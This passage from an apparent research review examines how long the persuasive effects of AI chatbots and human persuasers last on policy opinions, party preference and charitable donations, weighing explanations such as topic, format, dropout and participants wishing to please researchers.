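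In the British study, AI's lead over the human persuaders shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (95 percent confidence interval 0.5 to 2.4), but AI went from 1.8 times as persuasive as the humans to almost five times. The later ratio is especially uncertain because the human effect was only 0.4 points and could have been zero. In OpenAI's voice conversations, the gap in points also narrowed, but AI's relative position got worse.

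AI retained 14 percent of its initial effect and humans retained 5 percent, but these shares are also too uncertain to rank. Allowing only for error in the later effects, the intervals are about 3 to 26 percent for AI and −15 to 26 percent for humans. AI's remaining effect was clearly larger in points, but that may be only because its initial effect was larger.

Unequal dropout is unlikely to explain AI's remaining lead. People who talked with AI were about as likely to return as those who talked with humans, and the lead held up when the researchers reweighted the sample and tested less favourable assumptions about those who dropped out.

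In a separate experiment, the same research team had people talk with Claude Opus 4.6 or a professional canvasser, then let them give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and chose again how much to donate. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation, and Claude's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 15 pence to a statistically insignificant 1.4.

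The money raised on the first day still went to charity, so the immediate effect may matter most to a charity. A party that needs votes next spring has more reason to care about the later effect.

### Why some effects last longer

Elapsed time alone can't explain the differences. If GPT-4o's effect in the 2025 British experiment had kept falling at the rate of its first month, almost nothing would have been left after ten months. The 2026 conversations still had 14 percent of their effect by then, the same share that OpenAI's voice conversations had after one week. Perhaps most of the loss happens early and the rest fades slowly. To find out, researchers would need to resurvey random subsets of one sample at different dates.

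The topic may explain why the results for policies and parties differ. OpenAI asked about party preference, on which people keep hearing from both sides, while the British experiments asked about policies that most people rarely discuss. A changed opinion about such a policy may last because nobody challenges it. The conspiracy study is a partial exception, since believers presumably go on seeing material that supports their theory. Within the 2025 British experiment, the share of the change retained was similar for ten issues and for a much wider set (36 against 42 percent), but all of these issues were about policy, so the comparison doesn't test whether party preference behaves differently.

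Format has no consistent effect on how much of the initial persuasion lasts. In Britain, the written message retained a larger share of its initial effect than the conversation did, while in OpenAI's experiment, conversations retained a larger share than clips, for both AI and human persuaders. The British evidence is stronger because its later effects were larger relative to their errors, but neither experiment shows a reliable difference between formats.

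Factual arguments might last because people remember the facts, or because a fact gives them a reason they can repeat to themselves later. AI's effect didn't fade faster than the humans' effect, though this might have been expected: Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that AI's long, rapid messages may have left people less time to think of objections, and opinions formed with less scrutiny tend to be less stable. This isn't a clean test of either idea, since AI messages were both faster and more informative. A better test would randomly assign people to a factual or a storytelling prompt, with the same model and issues, and follow them up later.

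Some of the immediate effect may also have come from people trying to please the researchers. Months later, they have less reason to do so and may not remember which side the model took. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that a wish to please is therefore unlikely to explain effects that last for months. Their argument is convincing for the 1.9 points that remained, but the 11 points that disappeared could have been either real persuasion that faded or agreement that was never sincere.

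The donations are useful here because pleasing the researchers cost participants money. The effect on giving still vanished, which suggests that genuine influence can fade within months. But only £1 was at stake, and someone might give a few pence to avoid disappointing a persuasive stranger. A stricter test would be to ask people their opinions the next day in a survey that seemed unrelated. People should have forgotten little by then, so a large drop in the effect would suggest that they had wanted to please.

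The timing of the debrief could also affect the result. OpenAI presented the other side only after the second survey. Participants in the 2025 British experiment received a debrief at the end of the first session, and if it made some of them discount what the model had told them, the effects measured later are too low.

### More than one conversation

People who use a chatbot every day may hear its arguments again before the first effect has faded. Suppose each conversation moves someone 8.8 points and 36 percent of the accumulated effect remains after each month, as with GPT-4o on the ten British issues. With one conversation a month, the effect would eventually be about 14 points just after each conversation and 5 points just before the next. This assumes that later conversations work as well as the first, which is doubtful if they repeat the same arguments.

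*Talk2AI* (2026), a dataset of repeated conversations, offers a way to study whether attitude change lasts. Participants discussed one topic, such as climate change or health misinformation, with a randomly assigned model over four weeks. *Talk2AI* criticises earlier research for treating attitude change as a single end point. But each new conversation interrupts the fading of the last one's effect. Separating lasting influence from fresh persuasion would require another randomly chosen group who stopped the conversations after the first week and kept answering the questions.
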